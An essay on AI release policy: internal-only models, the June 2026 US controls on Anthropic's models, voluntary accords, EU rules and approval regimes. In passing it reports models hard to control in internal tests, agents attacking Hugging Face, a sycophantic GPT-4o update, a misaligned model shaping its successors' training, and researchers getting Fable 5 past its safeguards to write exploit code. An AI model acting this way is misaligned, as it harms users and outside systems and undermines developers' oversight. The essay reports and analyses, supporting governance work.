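Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises his recommendation to pause progress in the algorithms behind frontier AI until security and alignment are ready for further progress. He thinks delaying release would not be enough, because if a company built a superintelligence and held it back, there is a good chance that the system, or the methods for building it, would leak or be stolen.

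### Keeping the strongest models internal

Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, who told her that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models. These models are reportedly far more powerful than the public ones and have been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. One option under discussion is to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Her sources are anonymous, and alarmed people may be more willing to talk to a reporter, so her account can't show how common these views are among staff.

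Keeping a model internal would prevent some serious harms. A criminal can't use a model that only the company's employees can reach, and a million customers can't come to depend on it. If a model's main danger is misuse by outsiders, an internal release is much safer than a public one.

It offers much less protection against a model that might act against its own developer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were not being used by customers. A company is also likely to use its best internal model for AI research, where a misaligned model could influence the training of its successors. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models.

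The company would also lose most of what it learns from the public. A few thousand employees who mostly write software and do research wouldn't discover how a model treats a lonely teenager or answers a question in Swahili. They might also be slower to report a fault in a model that is making their work easier. Outside researchers couldn't check the company's claims about a model they had never used.

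A long internal period could also make progress discontinuous for everyone else. Suppose a company releases one model, keeps the next three to itself and then releases the fifth. Each model may be a small step beyond the one before, but the public takes four steps at once. Hospitals, banks and security teams would have no chance to adjust to the models in between. OpenAI lists time for society to adapt as one of the main benefits of iterative deployment, and that benefit depends on what people outside the company have seen.

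Developers have options between releasing a model fully and not releasing it at all. OpenAI said in 2025 that if a model's risks outweighed its benefits, the company might release it only to trusted users or in a constrained environment, or share the model's output while keeping the model private. Anthropic has already done something similar. One of its mathematicians used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. Sharing software or drug designs made by an AI is riskier, because a hidden fault could go unnoticed even after much more checking.

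OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even when that was costly, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. Delaying training, unlike delaying release, also postpones the risk that a model will misbehave inside the company or be stolen before it is released. Some of Mills's sources want to go further and stop training new models entirely. Researchers could then keep experimenting with existing models and would have more time to find out which of their remedies last.

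## Who should decide when a release goes further, and who bears the risk?

Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to release their strongest models, but most of the people a bad decision could harm work for neither company. A developer gains income and influence by widening access, while customers and the public bear much of the harm if something goes wrong.

Suppose a company could test a model for one more week before releasing it. The delay would cost the company $20 million in profit and its customers $10 million in lost benefits. There is a 2% chance that the extra week would reveal a fault that would otherwise do $2 billion of harm. On average, the week would prevent $40 million of harm at a cost of $30 million, so the delay is worthwhile. But if the company would pay for only a tenth of the harm, waiting would save it just $4 million on average, less than the $20 million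 in lost profit, so it does better by releasing the model now.

A law that made the company pay for all the harm would solve this problem, because waiting would then save it $40 million. But such a law might not be enough if a rival is about to launch a similar product. If customers who leave never come back, waiting the week might cost the company $60 million, and it would release the model at once despite being fully liable. Most of that extra $40 million would go to the rival, so society wouldn't lose it. A rule that made both companies wait would remove the pressure to release first.

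Some evidence suggests that testing has become shorter. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

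Automation makes the number of weeks a poor measure of how thorough testing was. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes "multiple weeks" of attacks on the model's safeguards. These included more than 700,000 hours of chip time spent searching for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get a model to ignore its safeguards across many kinds of request. One chip would need about 80 years to do this. But extra chips can't speed up the discovery of harms that take months of use to appear.

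The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that relaxing them did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met them.

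### The restrictions of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government became closely involved in deciding who could use new models.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order on voluntary government review of the most advanced models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few security partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic suspends both for everyone |
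| 26 June | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. OpenAI begins a limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls, and Fable 5 returns the next day |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) gave officials 60 days to design a review scheme. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the scheme covered. Developers could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they gave it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with officials. This is one step earlier than in many news reports, which described the 30 days as coming before public release. The order also rules out using the scheme to create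 a mandatory licence.

Trump had earlier postponed signing a similar order because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts had allowed 90 days.

The scheme did not yet exist when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, as Claude Mythos Preview had in April. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

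Officials gave several reasons for the export controls on Anthropic's models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 12 June, quotes an official who said the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes another official, who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

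The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off access for everyone. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies got Mythos 5 back first, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Users around the world regained Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after losing it.

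Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave a preview to about 20 customers because the government had asked it to begin with a small group, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). OpenAI said that such limits should not become the long-term default because they keep the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, people defending computer systems and partners abroad. It called the preview a short-term step while officials worked out a repeatable process.

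The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 8 July, quotes a source who said that the government had approved a wider launch. A White House official denied this, saying "no such permission is required or granted". That may be legally correct, but OpenAI had a strong reason to comply with a voluntary request because its main rival had just lost two products for more than two weeks.

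### Were the restrictions justified?

Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the controls on Anthropic. In their open letter, which Bracy quotes, they argued that the models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the government had taken useful tools away from defenders when no real risk justified it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told reporters that he had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no danger that other public models didn't also present.

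Anthropic's own tests support this. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but other people could check it. The critics could not assess any secret intelligence about who planned to use Fable 5, but withdrawing one model does little to stop a technique that works on its competitors.

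The criticism of the process is stronger still. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that officials acted on a third party's claim at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, without notice or published criteria. According to S&P Global (2026), a Commerce Department official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. Export-law specialists also doubted that the department had the legal authority to control software people use remotely. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release beforehand.

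The restrictions had some benefits. Anthropic built a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Officials gained time to strengthen government systems. Anthropic could probably have built the filter without taking the model away from everyone, since the model had been available for only three days and the reported technique was narrow.

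Limiting customers also didn't restrict OpenAI's internal use of GPT-5.6, and the break-in at Hugging Face began the day after the public launch. The government's tests may have been useful for deciding whether customers could safely have the model, but a review of releases doesn't cover every danger from a model its developer already uses.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

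*Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that on 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Board reviews and standards on internal controls are due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

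The auditors are therefore due to start before the standards exist. They can use the first month to learn how each company works, but without a common standard they can judge a company only by its own rules. They also depend on the company for their fees, a problem accounting has had too. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, and Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts. A government could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the auditor and charging the company for the work.

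Because the accord isn't binding, a company could still release a model against an auditor's advice. But the White House is considering turning the accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

Outsiders have also found it hard to judge the June order. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the review scheme, which the government had kept confidential. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), argues that officials should develop it openly. The government has good reason to keep its hacking tests secret, because a developer could train a model to pass them, but much less reason to conceal who decides, how long they have, or how a company can appeal.

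### European rules

The European Union relies more on duties set in advance. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to health, safety, rights or society. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which independent experts drafted, describes one way to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the duties also apply to companies that don't sign.

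Under the code, a developer itself decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, subject to scrutiny by the EU's AI Office. If a model goes above that level, the developer must not proceed until it has reduced the risk, and it may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The code lists staged access as one possible safeguard but doesn't require it for every model. A developer could, for example, start by keeping the weights private and admitting only vetted users, then let in more users as monitoring results arrive.

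The rules for the period after release are firmer. Developers who sign must keep collecting evidence, such as user feedback and incident reports, and give independent evaluators free access to the model. They must report serious disruption to critical infrastructure within two days of learning of it, a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model within five, and a death within ten. Such deadlines help only once a company knows about the problem, and OpenAI took about a week to connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in.

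For more specialised products, the AI Act also provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which developers try a system under official supervision before they sell it. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) explain how these sandboxes work in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*. A company might agree a testing plan with the regulator for software that ranks job applicants, then try it with a few employers. The regulator advises on the law and can stop the trial if it finds a serious threat to health, safety or rights. The company doesn't face fines as long as it follows the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith, but remains liable for harm to other people.

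This arrangement gives the company a reason to reveal its problems early, which an ordinary inspection doesn't. It works best when a product has one main use. A regulator can learn a lot about hiring software from ten employers, but it would have learned little from a sandbox of that size about how hundreds of millions of people would use ChatGPT. The Act originally gave every member state until August 2026 to set up a sandbox, and Spain opened the first national one.

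### Rules that expect to change

Adaptive regulation applies trial and error to the rules themselves. The government sets a rule, collects evidence about its effects, and reviews it on a planned date or after a particular event. The adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo proposed is a mathematical version of this. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies, because governments know little about them at first and the technologies keep changing.

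A planned review would have improved the June restrictions. For instance, the controls on Fable 5 could have expired after 14 days unless officials published their evidence and explained what Anthropic had to fix before the controls would be lifted. Officials could still have imposed the controls within hours.

Reviewing a rule on a fixed timetable can be too slow for AI. At its autumn 2026 pace, OpenAI would release about nine new models between reviews held every two years. A regulator could also review the rule whenever a model passes a set level of ability or a serious incident occurs, but it would need enough expert staff to do so repeatedly.

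Each review also gives companies another chance to weaken the rule, and a company that expects a looser version next year may put off complying with this one. People may react to a rule by avoiding it. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* calls these "reactive" risks, and advises governments to try to prevent harms and also prepare to cope with those the rule doesn't stop. The June controls produced such a reaction in Europe, where politicians called for AI that Washington couldn't switch off. If European companies respond by moving to open-weight models, the US government will have less control than before.

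Like other forms of trial and error, adaptive rules come too late if the first serious failure is irreversible. For extreme risks, the paper recommends working through possible disasters in advance instead of waiting for evidence that one is under way.

### Releases as social experiments

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society. When people have too little experience of a technology to know its risks and benefits, using it is partly a way to find out. He gives 16 conditions for such an experiment to be acceptable, drawing on the ethics of medical research. Public releases of AI have met some of the main conditions better than others.

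| Condition | How well have AI releases met it? |
|---|---|
| There is no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge | Partly. OpenAI could have tested its GPT-4o update for sycophancy before release |
| Someone monitors the effects and protects privacy | Mostly on the developer's own servers, but not with open weights |
| The people in charge can stop and are willing to | OpenAI began withdrawing the GPT-4o update after four days. X took about three weeks to disable Grok's editing of real people into revealing clothes |
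| They scale up deliberately | GPT-5.6 began with about 20 customers. The GPT-4o update reached all users in two days |
| The people affected know about the experiment and can leave it | Users usually can. The women in the pictures that Grok edited could not |
| A democratically legitimate body approves | Rarely. The June order makes government review voluntary |
| Vulnerable people get extra protection or a particular benefit | Unevenly. People prone to delusions got the flattering GPT-4o along with everyone else |
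| Those responsible can reverse the harm or will compensate for it | Often not. Victims may have to sue |

Developers do best on the conditions about running the trial, such as monitoring and stopping, and worst on those that give other people a say in it. A careful staged release can improve how developers run the trial without giving other people any more say.

Medical researchers ask each participant for informed consent. That doesn't work well for AI, because nobody can inform people about risks that nobody knows, and many of the people affected never use the product. Hugging Face, for example, hadn't agreed to take part in OpenAI's hacking test. But if everyone who might be affected had a veto, hardly any technology could go ahead. Van de Poel instead relies on approval by a legitimate public body and on ways for the people affected to influence the experiment and withdraw from it.

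Collective approval doesn't fully replace consent, because a majority may accept a risk that falls mainly on a minority, so he also asks for a fair distribution of risks and benefits. Elected governments can also make bad decisions. Officials of an elected administration imposed the June controls, but the people who lost access had no chance to object beforehand, and those outside the United States had no vote.

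### The people who have to wait

A staged release also harms people who would have benefited from getting the model sooner. Al Carns, a British MP, complained that British hospitals had been piloting Anthropic's model when a foreign government switched it off. Most users still had older models such as Claude Opus 4.8, so for 19 days they lost only the newer model's improvements over those.

The loss was greater for people defending computer systems. If attackers were going to have a similar model in six months, the early end of Anthropic's forecast, the 19-day suspension used up about a tenth of the defenders' lead. Delay does much less harm when attackers have no comparable tool on the way.

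Early access can help or harm the people who get it. Early partners in Project Glasswing could repair their software before their competitors could, whereas early users of the flattering GPT-4o got worse advice than people who stayed on the old version. Before choosing the first group, a developer should consider whether early access is likely to be mainly a benefit or a risk. If it is mainly a benefit, the developer needs a fair way to share it out, and if it is mainly a risk, the first users should at least be volunteers who understand that risk.

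A lottery among willing applicants would often be fairer than private negotiation. It would also produce better evidence, because the developer could compare applicants who got the model with similar ones who didn't. But it would be a poor way to distribute a tool like Mythos 5, because repairing software that a billion people use protects far more people than repairing one company's website.

### Resilience or permission?

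The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should put more effort into helping society withstand AI's harms than into restricting who has the technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI's effects will spread over decades because organisations and laws change slowly, even when inventions arrive quickly. They expect that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would be hard to enforce and would leave society dependent on companies that could fail.

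Phishing illustrates the argument for preferring defences outside the model. A request to write a polite email about an unpaid invoice looks the same whether it comes from an accountant or a fraudster, so the model may have no way to tell them apart. An email provider can see that the same message, with a suspicious link, went to 50,000 strangers. Its filter also works against phishing emails written with any model, including open-weight ones.

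Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan updated this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They now call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they don't assume this will lead to superintelligence, and they still expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI's effects appear. They want institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence.

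There is a strong case for resilience against fraud, propaganda and ordinary hacking, because resilience doesn't depend on predicting which model will cause the harm. But it is hard to build quickly. By June 2026 Glasswing's partners were finding flaws faster than people could repair them, and a small water company may need years to replace old equipment. If a new model could attack that equipment before it is replaced, delaying the model's release by even a few months could make a real difference. Resilience also offers little protection against a failure from which people could not recover.

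Supporters of mandatory approval want an outside body to decide whether the most dangerous models can go ahead. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed safety standards, compulsory reporting to regulators and ways to enforce compliance, possibly including licences. Mandatory approval would address the incentive problem because every company would face the same delay, so none would lose customers by being careful. A developer would also have to show that its model was safe enough before exposing other people to the risk. After its dispute with the government, Anthropic also called for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers.

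Eguiluz and colleagues point to aviation, where the chance of a fatal accident in the United States fell from about one in 25,000 departures in 1959 to one in 29 million in recent years. Regulation surely helped, but so did better engines, radar and decades of experience, and the figures can't show how much each contributed.

Requiring approval has drawbacks too. The 90-day review in the earlier drafts of Trump's order would last longer than the eleven weeks between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. A large company can afford to wait, but a small one might run out of money. Officials may also be too cautious, for the same reason as drug regulators. A government can also use its approval power for purposes other than safety. China requires developers to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public, and the assessment covers political content as well as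 safety.

These drawbacks are easiest to justify when a step is hard to reverse and could seriously harm people who never agreed to it. Publishing the weights of a model with dangerous hacking skills is such a step, whereas a company can withdraw a chatbot's new writing style within a day. A government could require approval for the first kind of step and leave the second to the developer, with monitoring and prompt reporting. It would still need to decide which models are dangerous enough to need approval, and the developer usually has the best information about that.

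An approval system for AI would also have to decide which stage of use first needs approval. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence of safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies, mostly in countries that had allowed its sale. But the American company had already given it to more than 1,000 doctors for trials, which needed no approval at the time, and 17 affected children were born in the United States. Congress tightened the rules for drug trials in 1962. If an AI approval system covered only public release, it would leave a similar gap, because staff and selected partners may already be using the model by then.
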